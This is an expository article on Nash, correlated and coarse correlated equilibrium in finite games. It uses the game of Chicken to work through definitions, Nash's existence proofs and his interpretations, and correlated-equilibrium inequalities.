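# Nash, correlated and coarse correlated equilibrium in finite games: definitions, inclusions and existence

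## Finite games, mixed strategies and joint distributions

An equilibrium is a way of playing a game that no player wants to depart from alone. Nash, correlated and coarse correlated equilibrium are three versions of this idea for games with finitely many players and actions. In a Nash equilibrium, the players randomise independently. In a correlated equilibrium, a trusted outsider may draw all the players' actions jointly and tell each player privately which action to take, and no player gains by disobeying after hearing the advice. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, the players decide whether to follow the outsider before hearing the advice, and no player gains by choosing one fixed action instead. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium, and every finite game has at least one of each.

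### Players, actions and payoffs

A finite normal-form game consists of players i = 1, …, n, a finite set Aᵢ of mᵢ actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The players choose their actions separately and simultaneously. An action profile a = (a₁, …, aₙ) contains one action for each player. To single out player i, we write a = (aᵢ, a₋ᵢ), where a₋ᵢ contains the other players' actions. The payoff uᵢ(a) is a real number that measures how good the profile a is for player i.

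Chicken is a standard example. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can Swerve or go Straight. Each cell in the table below lists first the payoff to the driver who chooses the row, then the payoff to the driver who chooses the column.

| | Column driver: Swerve | Column driver: Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Row driver: Swerve** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Row driver: Straight** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

A driver does best by going Straight while the other swerves, second best when both swerve, third best by swerving alone, and worst when both go Straight and crash. Any payoffs in that order make a game of Chicken, according to Forges and Ray (2024), *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, a survey of the literature on correlated play. The numbers used here are the four corners of a three-by-three game in Aumann (1974), *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, which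 introduced correlated equilibrium.

When outcomes are random, the sizes of the payoffs matter as well as their order. A payoff of 6 for mutual swerving means that a driver likes it exactly as much as a gamble with a 6/7 chance of the outcome worth 7 and a 1/7 chance of a crash, which is worth 0, since 6/7 × 7 + 1/7 × 0 = 6. The theory does not depend on whether one driver's 6 is the same amount of satisfaction as the other's.

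A game with several rounds can be written in normal form, where everyone moves at once, if each "action" is a complete plan for all the rounds. This translation raises no conceptual problem for Nash equilibrium, but Forges and Ray point out that for correlated equilibrium it omits the private information that players might also receive from outside the game between rounds.

### Mixed strategies and best responses

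A mixed strategy sᵢ is a probability distribution over player i's own actions. A pure strategy is the special case in which the player chooses one action with certainty. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, treats a player's mixed strategies as the points of a simplex whose corners are the pure strategies. The simplex is a line segment if the player has two actions, a triangle if there are three, and so on.

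If every player randomises independently, the probability of a profile is the product of the separate probabilities, and player i's expected payoff is

uᵢ(s) = Σₐ s₁(a₁) × … × sₙ(aₙ) × uᵢ(a),

where the sum runs over all action profiles a. Suppose that in Chicken the row driver swerves with probability x and the column driver with probability y. The row driver's expected payoff is then

6xy + 2x(1 − y) + 7(1 − x)y + 0(1 − x)(1 − y) = 2x + 7y − 3xy.

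A best response is a strategy that maximizes a player's expected payoff given the other players' strategies. *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) uses the word "counters" for the same relation. For the row driver, the part of the payoff that depends on x is x(2 − 3y). If the column driver swerves with probability below 2/3, this part grows with x, so the best response is to Swerve. Above 2/3, the best response is to go Straight. At exactly 2/3, the row driver's choice doesn't affect their own payoff, so every mixture is a best response.

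As the example also illustrates, a player's expected payoff is linear in that player's own probabilities when the others' strategies are fixed, so no mixture can beat the best pure action in it. To check whether a player can gain by changing strategy, it is therefore enough to try each of the player's actions. All three equilibrium definitions rely on this, which is why they reduce to a finite list of inequalities.

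An action is dominated, and so never a best response, if some other action gives its player more whatever the others do. Chicken has no dominated action, because Straight is better against Swerve (7 rather than 6) and Swerve is better against Straight (2 rather than 0). The prisoner's dilemma has one for each player. In the version in Kandasamy's *General Sum Games*, two suspects each choose to betray the other or stay loyal. If the other suspect betrays, a suspect serves three years after betraying and five after staying loyal. If the other stays loyal, a suspect goes free after betraying and serves one year after staying loyal. Loyalty is therefore dominated, even though both suspects would serve less time if both stayed loyal than if both betrayed.

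Nash uses a wider notion of dominance, in which the better alternative may be a mixed strategy. For example, suppose a player has three actions and the opponent has two. Top gives the player a payoff of 3 against the opponent's first action and 0 against the second, Bottom gives 0 and 3, and Middle always gives 1. Neither Top nor Bottom alone dominates Middle, but tossing a fair coin between them yields 1.5 on average against either action, so Middle is never a best response.

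### Joint and product distributions

Unlike a mixed strategy, which describes a single player, a joint distribution p assigns a probability p(a) to every action profile a, and these probabilities add up to one. Player i's expected payoff under p is Σₐ p(a)uᵢ(a).

The marginal probability of player i's action aᵢ is the sum of p over all profiles in which player i plays aᵢ. Similarly, the marginal distribution over the other players' actions is p₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ) = Σ p(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ), summed over player i's actions. The conditional distribution p(a₋ᵢ | aᵢ) gives the probabilities of the others' actions for someone who knows that player i's action is aᵢ. It equals p(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) divided by the marginal probability of aᵢ, and is defined only when that probability is positive.

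A joint distribution p is a product distribution if p(a) equals the product of the players' marginal probabilities for every profile a. The players' actions are then statistically independent, and p contains no more information than a list of mixed strategies. Only one of the following two joint distributions for Chicken is a product distribution.

| Row driver, column driver | Payoffs | Product distribution | Three-cell distribution |
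|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve, Swerve | 6, 6 | 4/9 | 1/3 |
| Swerve, Straight | 2, 7 | 2/9 | 1/3 |
| Straight, Swerve | 7, 2 | 2/9 | 1/3 |
| Straight, Straight | 0, 0 | 1/9 | 0 |

In both columns, each driver swerves with probability 2/3 and goes Straight with probability 1/3. Because these marginals are the same, an observer who watched only one driver could not tell the two distributions apart, however many repetitions they saw.

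The conditional distributions differ. Under the product distribution, the chance that the column driver swerves is (4/9)/(2/3) = 2/3 if the row driver swerves and (2/9)/(1/3) = 2/3 if the row driver goes Straight, so the row driver's action carries no information about the column driver's. Under the three-cell distribution, the chance that the column driver swerves is 1/2 if the row driver swerves and 1 if the row driver goes Straight, so a row driver who knows only their own action has learned something about the column driver's action.

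This dependence comes from a common source, not from one driver influencing the other, since both still choose at the same moment. For example, a traffic light may show green to one road and red to the other, with each road getting green half the time. If both drivers obey it, each of the two cells where exactly one car swerves has probability 1/2, and either driver can work out the other's action with certainty from their own.

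No pair of independent mixed strategies produces the three-cell distribution. Drivers who randomise independently avoid every crash only if at least one of them never goes Straight, but under the three-cell distribution each goes Straight a third of the time. Each driver's expected payoff is (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5 under the three-cell distribution and 14/3, or about 4.67, under the product distribution.

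In larger games, a joint distribution has far more free probabilities than a profile of mixed strategies. Ten players with two actions each have 1,024 action profiles, so a joint distribution has 1,023 free probabilities, while ten mixed strategies have ten. With three or more players, a joint distribution can also fail to be a product distribution even if every pair of players is independent. Suppose two players each toss a fair coin to choose between actions A and B, and a third plays A exactly when the first two choose the same action. Any two of these players are independent, but their actions determine the remaining player's action, so the joint distribution is not a product distribution.

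### One question and two choices

Suppose that a joint distribution p is proposed for a game and all the players know it. All three equilibrium concepts require that no player would gain by deviating alone while the others keep to the proposed play. Gaining means getting a strictly higher expected payoff, so p can still be an equilibrium if a deviation would give a player the same payoff. Nash set out a theory "based on the absence of coalitions", and none of the three definitions rules out that two players could do better by deviating together.

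This question leads to three definitions, depending on two choices. The first is whether p must be a product distribution. Players can carry out a product distribution with private coins or dice. For any other distribution they need a correlation device, which is anything outside the game that draws a random outcome and gives each player some information about it. The simplest device to reason about is a mediator who draws an action profile from p and tells each player only their own action in it. This action is the player's recommendation, and it is also a signal, since it may reveal something about what the others were told.

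The other choice is when players commit. According to Farina (2024), in *Setting and equilibria*, this is the only difference between correlated and coarse correlated equilibrium. Players commit after seeing the recommendation in a correlated equilibrium and before seeing it in a coarse one. The timing determines which probabilities a player should use when considering a deviation. Before hearing a recommendation, a row driver facing the three-cell distribution can use only the marginal probability that the other car swerves, which is 2/3. After hearing a recommendation, the driver should use the conditional probability, which is 1/2 after "Swerve" and 1 after "Straight".

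| | Must the players' actions be independent? | When does a player consider deviating? |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | Yes | Before or after, with the same result |
| Correlated equilibrium | No | After seeing the recommendation |
| Coarse correlated equilibrium | No | Before seeing the recommendation |

The two choices, with two options each, give three concepts rather than four because timing makes no difference when the players' actions are independent. Brandl (2026) observes in *Axioms for Correlated Equilibrium* that a recommendation drawn from a product distribution does not change a player's beliefs about the others. In the product distribution for Chicken, the row driver expects the column driver to swerve with probability 2/3 both before and after receiving either recommendation.

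### When the concepts appeared

Nash defined what is now called Nash equilibrium in a two-page note in 1950 and published a fuller paper in 1951. In 1957 the statistician James Hannan, who was working on repeated games rather than equilibrium, published bounds on regret. Regret is how much more a player would have earned over past rounds by changing the actions played in a specified way, and Hannan considered a change to a single action throughout. According to *A Conversation with James Hannan* (Gilliland and Ramamoorthi, 2010), few people beyond Hannan's students knew the details. Gilliland and Ramamoorthi suspect that his cryptic writing and notation were the reason. Computer scientists rediscovered the results in the 1990s. Aumann introduced correlated play in 1974, in the first paper published in the *Journal of Mathematical Economics*, though the term "correlated equilibrium" first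 appeared in a paper by Robert Rosenthal the same year. In *Strategically zero-sum games* (1978), Moulin and Vial widened the set of correlation schemes to include those that players must accept or refuse in advance, but they gave the result no special name. Forges and Ray trace the term "coarse correlated equilibrium" to a 2004 book by Peyton Young. By then, researchers on learning in games had independently arrived at the same concept and named it the Hannan set.

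## Nash equilibrium: players who randomise independently

A Nash equilibrium is a list of mixed strategies, one for each player, in which every strategy is a best response to the others. Let σ = (σ₁, …, σₙ) be such a list, let σᵢ(a) be the probability that player i plays action a, and let σ₋ᵢ stand for the strategies of everyone except player i. Then σ is a Nash equilibrium if

uᵢ(σ) ≥ uᵢ(sᵢ, σ₋ᵢ)

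for every player i and every mixed strategy sᵢ that player i could use instead. Equivalently, a Nash equilibrium is a product distribution from which no player gains by deviating.

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that each player in such a game has a strategy that maximises their guaranteed payoff, and that the largest win one player can guarantee equals the smallest limit the other can guarantee on their losses. The Nash equilibria of a zero-sum game are exactly the pairs of these strategies. Nash extended the idea of mutually optimal play to games with any finite number of players, whose interests need not be opposed.

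### Pure deviations and the indifference condition

The definition contains infinitely many inequalities, one for each mixed strategy that a player could switch to, but it is enough to check those for single actions. A mixed strategy's payoff is a weighted average of the payoffs from its actions, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. Therefore σ is a Nash equilibrium exactly when uᵢ(σ) ≥ uᵢ(a, σ₋ᵢ) for every player i and every action a in Aᵢ. This gives m₁ + … + mₙ inequalities, or four in Chicken and twenty in a game with ten players and two actions each.

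The same averaging argument shows which actions a player can use in equilibrium. Let M be the highest payoff that any single action gives player i against σ₋ᵢ. In equilibrium uᵢ(σ) must equal M, since it can't be lower without leaving a profitable deviation and can't be higher because it is an average. But if player i gave positive probability to an action that paid less than M, the average would fall below M. Therefore

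if σᵢ(a) > 0, then uᵢ(a, σ₋ᵢ) = max_b uᵢ(b, σ₋ᵢ).

In a Nash equilibrium, a player who mixes several actions gets the same expected payoff from each of them, and no unused action pays more. This is called the indifference condition. Conversely, if every action a player uses earns the maximum expected payoff available against the others' strategies, the player cannot gain by deviating. A strictly dominated action never attains this maximum, so it has probability zero in every Nash equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, betrayal strictly dominates silence, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both suspects to betray.

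The condition also lets one find equilibria by hand, by guessing which actions each player uses, solving the equations that make those actions equally good, and checking that the unused actions do no better. Nash solved a small poker game for three players along these lines. Each player puts in two chips and receives one card, high or low with equal chance, and the players take turns to bet two more chips or pass. Nash used dominance and proofs by contradiction to eliminate most of the possible bets, which left four unknown probabilities and a system of equations with one admissible solution. At this equilibrium, the first player opens with a high card with probability (21 − √321)/10, or about 31%, which is irrational even though the rules contain only whole numbers. If the first two players pass, the third bluffs with a low card 64% of the time. The third player wins 0.243 chips per hand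 on average, at the expense of the other two.

### The three equilibria of Chicken

As before, let x be the probability that the row driver swerves and y the probability that the column driver does. The row driver is indifferent between the two actions when y = 2/3. The game is symmetric, so the column driver is indifferent when x = 2/3.

If the row driver swerves for certain, the column driver prefers Straight, which gives a payoff of 7 rather than 6. Against Straight, the row driver prefers to swerve, for a payoff of 2 rather than 0, so this is an equilibrium. If the row driver goes Straight for certain, the same reasoning with the drivers exchanged gives another equilibrium. In the remaining case the row driver mixes, and the indifference condition requires y = 2/3. The column driver therefore mixes too, which requires x = 2/3.

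| Equilibrium | Row driver's payoff | Column driver's payoff | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row swerves, column goes straight | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| Row goes straight, column swerves | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Each swerves with probability 2/3 | 14/3 | 14/3 | 1/9 |

In the mixed equilibrium, each driver's expected payoff is 7 × 2/3 = 14/3 from going Straight and therefore also from swerving. Both go Straight with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. The equilibrium's joint distribution is the product distribution tabulated for Chicken in the previous section.

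The row driver earns 14/3 from any mixture against the column driver's equilibrium strategy, and the probability 2/3 serves only to keep the column driver indifferent. As a result, a change in one driver's payoffs changes the other driver's strategy. If a crash becomes worse for the row driver alone, at −10 instead of 0, the row driver is indifferent when 6y + 2(1 − y) = 7y − 10(1 − y), which gives y = 12/13. The column driver therefore swerves more often in the new mixed equilibrium, while the row driver still swerves with probability 2/3. The row driver's expected payoff rises from about 4.67 to about 5.69.

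John Harsanyi thought mixed equilibria could be unstable because players have many equally good alternatives. *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994) describes his solution, which lets the payoffs fluctuate a little. Almost every mixed equilibrium then corresponds to an equilibrium of the modified game in which players have definite reasons for what they do.

In Chicken, for example, suppose that going Straight gives each driver a small extra payoff θ, drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.1, and that neither driver knows the other's θ. A driver whose opponent swerves with probability y should go Straight if 7y + θ > 6y + 2(1 − y), or θ > 2 − 3y. If both drivers go Straight only when θ exceeds the same cutoff t, each swerves with probability 10t, so t = 2 − 30t and t = 2/31. Each driver then swerves with probability 20/31, or about 0.645, and this approaches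 2/3 as the range of θ shrinks to zero. Neither driver randomises, but each looks random to the other, who doesn't know their θ.

### Nash's two interpretations

The simplest argument for Nash equilibrium is that it requires nothing outside the game. Each player needs at most a private way of randomising, and the players need no common signal. In his doctoral thesis of May 1950, Nash defined non-cooperative games as those in which the players have no prior communication that bears on the play. If the players have no contact and observe nothing in common, nothing correlates their choices, so a product distribution is the correct description of their play.

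Nash's thesis gives two reasons why the players' strategies should be best responses to each other. According to Kuhn and colleagues, neither appears in any of Nash's other publications.

One answer concerns a game that rational players play once. Nash asked what a rational prediction of their behaviour would be. He required that it be unique, that the players be able to work it out, and that knowing it not lead any of them to "act out of conformity with the prediction". A prediction that isn't a Nash equilibrium fails the last requirement, because at least one player who believed it would do better by departing from it. Eric van Damme, an economist who took part in the 1994 seminar, called a theory of rational behaviour self-destroying if it recommended anything other than a Nash equilibrium. Nash called this interpretation "rationalistic and idealizing", since it requires the players to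 know the whole structure of the game.

The argument shows that if there is a unique rational prediction, it must be a Nash equilibrium. It doesn't show that a unique prediction exists, and Chicken has three equilibria. If each driver follows the equilibrium that gives them 7, both go Straight and crash. Nash reserved the word "solution" for games in which combining players' strategies from different equilibria always produces another equilibrium, as it does in zero-sum games but not in Chicken.

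Later theorists tried to choose among equilibria on other grounds. One of Nash's examples has two pure equilibria, at the top left and bottom right of the table below, and one mixed equilibrium.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 2 | −1, −4 |
| **Bottom** | −4, −1 | 2, 1 |

Nash remarked that "empirical tests" showed a tendency towards the top-left equilibrium, without giving details. Harsanyi and Selten's theory of risk dominance gives a reason. For each equilibrium, it multiplies together the amounts the players would each lose by deviating alone, and the equilibrium with the larger product is the less risky one to aim for. The losses are 5 and 6 at the top left, with a product of 30, and 3 and 2 at the bottom right, with a product of 6. In Chicken, however, the losses at either pure equilibrium are 1 and 2, so the products are equal.

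Nash proved that every finite game has a symmetric equilibrium, meaning one that treats interchangeable players alike. In Chicken, only the mixed equilibrium is symmetric. If nothing distinguishes the drivers, it is the only equilibrium a theorist can recommend without arbitrarily favouring one of them.

Another defence of Nash equilibrium is that players who could talk before the game, but could not bind themselves, would have no reason to break an agreement to play one. *What is rational about Nash equilibria?* (Risse, 2000) discusses this and several other arguments for equilibrium play in one-off games. The argument is an imperfect fit for Nash equilibrium because players who can talk could also agree to act on the same coin toss, and their actions would then no longer be independent.

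Nash's other answer, the "mass-action" interpretation, doesn't assume rational players. Each position in the game has a large population of people. In each round, one person drawn at random from each population plays the game, and the frequency of each action in each population is stable. People don't need to know the structure of the game or reason about their opponents. They only learn from experience how well their own actions do. Since people in different positions don't collaborate, the probability of an action profile is the product of the frequencies of its actions in the separate populations. If people learn which actions do best, they stop using the others, so the frequencies satisfy the indifference condition and form a Nash equilibrium.

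On this reading, nobody has to randomise. In the mixed equilibrium of Chicken, two thirds of the drivers could always swerve and the other third always go Straight. Nash expected only an approximate equilibrium in practice, because people's information, their use of it and the stability of the frequencies would all be imperfect.

The economist Jörgen Weibull, also at the 1994 seminar, studied when such populations would reach an equilibrium. If people switch towards some action with an above-average payoff whenever there is one, even if no one currently uses it, then any state in which the frequencies stop changing is a Nash equilibrium. If people only imitate others in their own population, the frequencies can also stop changing at a state that is not a Nash equilibrium. For example, if every driver swerves, no one switches to Straight because there is no one going Straight to copy. But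 a few newcomers who went Straight would get 7 instead of 6, and others would imitate them. Weibull showed that under a broad class of imitation rules, states that withstand small disturbances of this kind are Nash equilibria.

The reverse isn't true, and in Chicken the outcome depends on whether the drivers come from one population or two. If row and column drivers come from separate populations and slightly more than 2/3 of the column drivers swerve, row drivers earn more by going Straight, so more of them do. This gives column drivers a stronger reason to swerve, and the populations drift towards a pure equilibrium in which one side always gives way. If all drivers come from a single population and more than 2/3 swerve, everyone earns more by going Straight, so the proportion who swerve falls back to 2/3.

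Biologists arrived at the single-population version independently in the 1970s, when John Maynard Smith and George Price looked for strategies that mutants could not displace. The mixed equilibrium of Chicken is such a strategy. Against a mutant that swerves with probability x, a driver who swerves with probability 2/3 earns 3(2/3 − x)² more than another such mutant would.

*Finite-Population "Mass-Action" and Evolutionary Stability* (2011) qualifies Nash's remark that the populations need not be large as long as the assumptions still hold. It shows that some equilibria have no mass-action counterpart in finite populations. For mixed equilibria of two-player games with two actions per player, a counterpart exists exactly when the equilibrium meets a slightly weaker version of the biologists' stability condition.

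### Gains that independent players cannot reach

The main drawback of Nash equilibrium compared with correlated play is that players can miss gains from coordination. In Chicken, the mixed equilibrium is fair but causes a crash one time in nine. The pure equilibria avoid the crash, but one driver gets only 2. The three-cell distribution from the previous section also avoids the crash and gives each driver 5 on average, while no Nash equilibrium gives both drivers that much.

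The loss can be much larger. Daskalakis (2023), in *Topics in Multiagent Learning*, considers two drivers at a crossing who can each Stop or Go. A driver who stops gets 0, a driver who goes while the other stops gets 1, and if both go, each gets −100. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver goes with probability 1/101. They crash about once in ten thousand crossings, but about 98% of the time both stop. By the indifference condition, each driver's expected payoff equals the payoff from stopping, which is 0. A traffic light that lets each road go half the time gives each driver 1/2 on average and causes no accidents. Obeying it is in each driver's interest, since a driver who sees red expects the other to go.

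How much a signal helps depends on the payoffs. In the version of Chicken used here, a light that alternated between the two pure equilibria would give each driver an average of (7 + 2)/2 = 4.5, slightly less than the 14/3 from independent randomisation. Both drivers can get more than 14/3 only if the signal sometimes has them both swerve. In the prisoner's dilemma no signal helps, because loyalty is dominated. The prisoners do badly because of their incentives alone, whereas the drivers do badly because they lack a way to coordinate. The mathematician Albert Tucker devised the prisoners' story in 1950 for a seminar with psychologists, as an example of an equilibrium that is bad for everyone.

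A defender of Nash equilibrium can reply that the analyst has left something out of the game. Nash proposed to study cooperation by writing the negotiations into a larger non-cooperative game and finding its equilibria. Similarly, if drivers can see a traffic light, the description of the game should include it. The disagreement is then partly about modelling. The analyst can add the players' signals to the game if they are known, but otherwise assuming independence may exclude outcomes that the players can reach.

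### Nash's existence theorem

Some games have no equilibrium in pure strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, at least one player can gain by switching from any pair of gestures, and the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each gesture with probability 1/3. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium when players may randomise. By contrast, the stable sets that von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had proposed as solutions for games with more than two players do not always exist.

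The 1951 proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem: every continuous function from a convex, closed and bounded set to itself maps some point to itself. A convex set contains the whole line segment between any two of its points, and a closed set contains its boundary. In one dimension, if f maps the interval from 0 to 1 continuously into itself, then f(x) − x is at least zero at x = 0 and at most zero at x = 1, so it must equal zero somewhere in the interval. The theorem can fail if the set isn't convex. For example, a ring isn't convex because it has a hole, and rotating it by a quarter turn moves every point.

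For a finite game, the relevant set contains all lists of mixed strategies σ. Each player's mixed strategies form a simplex, and the set of lists is the product of these simplices, which is convex, closed and bounded. Nash defined a function on this set that shifts each player's probabilities towards actions that would improve on the current payoff. Player i's gain from action a is

gᵢ(a) = max(0, uᵢ(a, σ₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(σ)),

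so gᵢ(a) is positive if switching to a would help player i and zero otherwise. The function replaces each probability σᵢ(a) by

σᵢ′(a) = (σᵢ(a) + gᵢ(a)) / (1 + Σ_b gᵢ(b)).

The new numbers are non-negative, and for each player they add up to one because the numerators add up to the denominator, 1 + Σ_b gᵢ(b). The function therefore takes lists of mixed strategies to lists of mixed strategies. It is also continuous, because expected payoffs are polynomials in the probabilities, taking the larger of zero and a continuous quantity preserves continuity, and the denominator is never less than one. By Brouwer's theorem, the function leaves some list σ unchanged.

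It remains to show that no player has a positive gain at such a σ. Take any player i. The payoff uᵢ(σ) is an average of the payoffs from the actions that player i uses, so at least one action a in use pays no more than the average. For this action gᵢ(a) = 0. Since the function leaves σ unchanged,

σᵢ(a) = σᵢ(a) / (1 + Σ_b gᵢ(b)).

Since σᵢ(a) is positive, the denominator must be one, so the gains add up to zero. None is negative, so each is zero, which means that no action gives player i more than σᵢ does. The same holds for every player, and since checking pure deviations is enough, σ is a Nash equilibrium. Conversely, all gains are zero at a Nash equilibrium, so every equilibrium is a fixed point of the function.

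Suppose both drivers in Chicken start with probability 1/2 on each action. The expected payoff is (6 + 2)/2 = 4 from Swerve, (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5 from Straight, and 3.75 from the mixture, so the gain from Swerve is 0.25 and the gain from Straight is zero. Applying the function once changes each driver's probability of Swerve to (0.5 + 0.25)/(1 + 0.25) = 0.6 and of Straight to 0.5/1.25 = 0.4. Two further steps take the probability of Swerve to about 0.63 and then 0.64, approaching 2/3.

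The proof doesn't depend on this progress. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists, but it doesn't imply that repeated steps lead to one. Finding an equilibrium in a large game can be very hard.

### The 1950 proof and the role of finiteness

Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply to the more direct approach of sending each list of strategies to the players' best responses and looking for a list that is a best response to itself. The theorem requires a continuous map, and best responses can jump, as the row driver's does in Chicken when y passes 2/3.

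Nash's two-page proof of 1950 handles the jump by using the whole set of best responses to each list of strategies. It relies on Shizuo Kakutani's 1941 theorem, which extends Brouwer's to rules that assign a set to each point. Each set must be non-empty and convex, and the graph of the rule must be closed, which means that if a sequence of lists converges and best responses to them also converge, the limit of the responses is a best response to the limit of the lists. Kakutani's theorem then gives a list that belongs to its own set of best responses.

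Both conditions hold in a finite game. If two strategies are best responses to the same opposing strategies, any mixture of them earns the same maximum payoff, so the set of best responses is convex. The graph is closed because payoffs are continuous. In Chicken, the graph of the row driver's best responses consists of a line at x = 1, a line at x = 0 and a vertical segment that joins them at y = 2/3. The column driver's graph has the same shape with the axes exchanged, and the two graphs meet at the three equilibria.

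David Gale suggested that Nash use Kakutani's theorem. Nash's thesis contains a different proof, based on Brouwer's theorem. Nash allowed players to use only actions whose payoffs were within a small margin of the best, with more weight on the better ones, which made the responses continuous. For each margin, the responses have a fixed point, and as the margins shrink to zero, some sequence of these points converges to an equilibrium. With a margin of 0.1 in Chicken, each driver swerves with probability 0.651 at the symmetric fixed point. The 1951 proof needs no limit because its fixed points are already equilibria, and Nash described it as "a considerable improvement" on the 1950 proof.

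All three proofs rely on the game being finite. With finitely many players and actions, a list of mixed strategies is a point in a finite-dimensional space, where the fixed-point theorems apply to closed and bounded sets. Each expected payoff is a finite sum and so is continuous, and each player has a best action against any given strategies of the others. Infinite games can lack these properties and may have no equilibrium. For example, if two players each name a whole number and the larger number wins, there is no equilibrium because at least one player can always raise their chance of winning by naming larger numbers.

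## Correlated equilibrium: players who receive a private recommendation

Correlated equilibrium drops the requirement that players randomise independently. The mediator draws from a joint distribution p and recommends aᵢ to player i. Farina notes that the mediator cannot enforce this advice, so player i can still play another action bᵢ. The distribution p is a correlated equilibrium if no player gains by disobeying a recommendation after seeing it, when the others obey theirs.

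### Two forms of the definition

A player who has heard aᵢ should judge the others by the conditional distribution p(a₋ᵢ | aᵢ). So p is a correlated equilibrium if

Σ p(a₋ᵢ | aᵢ) uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ≥ Σ p(a₋ᵢ | aᵢ) uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

for every player i, every recommendation aᵢ that has positive probability and every alternative bᵢ. Both sums run over the other players' actions a₋ᵢ. In other words, each recommended action is a best response to what the recommendation reveals about the others.

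The same conditional probabilities appear on both sides because disobeying a recommendation doesn't change what the player has learned from it. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, explains that when a player's own action seems to help predict the actions of others, the player is really relying on the information that led to the choice. A driver who hears "Swerve" and goes Straight anyway still faces an opponent whose advice the mediator drew together with "Swerve".

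The other form of the definition avoids conditional probabilities. For every player i and every pair of actions aᵢ and bᵢ,

Σ p(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0,

where the sum again runs over a₋ᵢ. To get from the first form to this one, multiply both sides by the marginal probability of aᵢ, which turns each p(a₋ᵢ | aᵢ) into p(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ), and move everything to the left. Dividing by the same number leads back. If the marginal probability of aᵢ is zero, the first form imposes no condition, and the second reduces to 0 ≥ 0. The two forms therefore agree in every case.

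The second form is easier to work with because it is linear in p. Player i contributes mᵢ(mᵢ − 1) inequalities, excluding the trivial ones with bᵢ = aᵢ. Chicken therefore has four inequalities, and a game with ten players and two actions each has twenty. As with Nash equilibrium, mixed deviations add no further constraints.

Aumann and Farina both start from a third version, in which a player considers a complete rule for responding to recommendations, such as "go Straight whatever I hear" or "always do the opposite". A rule is a function φ from Aᵢ to itself, and p is a correlated equilibrium if no rule raises any player's expected payoff. The gain from a rule is the sum of its gains after each recommendation, so a profitable rule must include at least one recommendation that the player gains by disobeying. Conversely, if a player gains by disobeying one recommendation, then disobeying it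 and obeying all the others is a profitable rule. A player with ten actions has ten billion rules, but checking 90 inequalities is therefore enough.

The inequalities rule out any recommendation to play a strictly dominated action. If bᵢ gives player i a higher payoff than aᵢ whatever the others do, every bracket in the sum is negative, so every p(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) must be zero. Aumann illustrates this with a prisoner's dilemma in which both players get 2 if they stay loyal and 1 if they betray each other, while a lone betrayer gets 6 and the victim 0. Tossing a coin to decide who betrays whom would give each player 3 on average, more than mutual loyalty. But the player the coin picks as the victim would get 1 instead of 0 by betraying too, so the scheme is not a correlated equilibrium.

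A correlated equilibrium can recommend weakly dominated actions. An action is weakly dominated if some other action never does worse and sometimes does better. Suppose two players each get 1 if they play Top and Left, and 0 otherwise. Bottom and Right are weakly dominated, but always recommending them is a correlated equilibrium because neither player can get more than 0 by disobeying alone. If the mediator sometimes recommended Left to the column player by mistake, the row player would do better with Top. *Correlated Perfect Equilibrium* (Huang, Kline and Man, 2025) defines a stricter concept based on mediator errors of this general kind. Its equilibria never give weakly dominated actions positive probability, and every finite game has at least one.

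### The correlated equilibria of Chicken

Let s be the probability that both drivers swerve, r the probability that only the row driver does, c the probability that only the column driver does, and d the probability of a crash. When the row driver hears "Swerve", the inequality is 6s + 2r ≥ 7s + 0r, which simplifies to 2r ≥ s. When the row driver hears "Straight", it is 7c + 0d ≥ 6c + 2d, which simplifies to c ≥ 2d. The column driver's inequalities follow by symmetry.

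| Recommendation | Row driver obeys if | Column driver obeys if |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 2r ≥ s | 2c ≥ s |
| Straight | c ≥ 2d | r ≥ 2d |

These conditions take the 2/3 threshold from the drivers' best responses and apply it to each recommendation separately. A driver will obey "Swerve" only if the chance that the other swerves, given the recommendation, is at most 2/3, and will obey "Straight" only if it is at least 2/3.

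The three-cell distribution, with s = r = c = 1/3 and d = 0, satisfies all four inequalities strictly. A second distribution puts probability 1/2 on both drivers swerving and 1/4 on each pure Nash equilibrium, so s = 1/2, r = c = 1/4 and d = 0. The next table gives the row driver's position after each recommendation, and the column driver's is the same.

| Distribution | Driver hears | How often | Chance the other swerves | Payoff from obeying | Payoff from disobeying |
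|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three cells at 1/3 | Swerve | 2/3 | 1/2 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Three cells at 1/3 | Straight | 1/3 | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | Swerve | 3/4 | 2/3 | 14/3 | 14/3 |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | Straight | 1/4 | 1 | 7 | 6 |

A driver told "Straight" knows the other will swerve, because the mediator never recommends a crash. Under the three-cell distribution, a driver told "Swerve" faces an opponent who is equally likely to go Straight or swerve, so going Straight carries too great a risk of a crash. Privacy matters because a driver who knew that both had been told "Swerve" would go Straight and collect 7.

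No lottery over the Nash equilibria can give both drivers an average payoff of 5, as the three-cell distribution does. The drivers' payoffs add up to 9 in each pure equilibrium and 28/3 in the mixed one, so a lottery gives them at most 28/3 in total on average, which is less than the 10 they get with the mediator.

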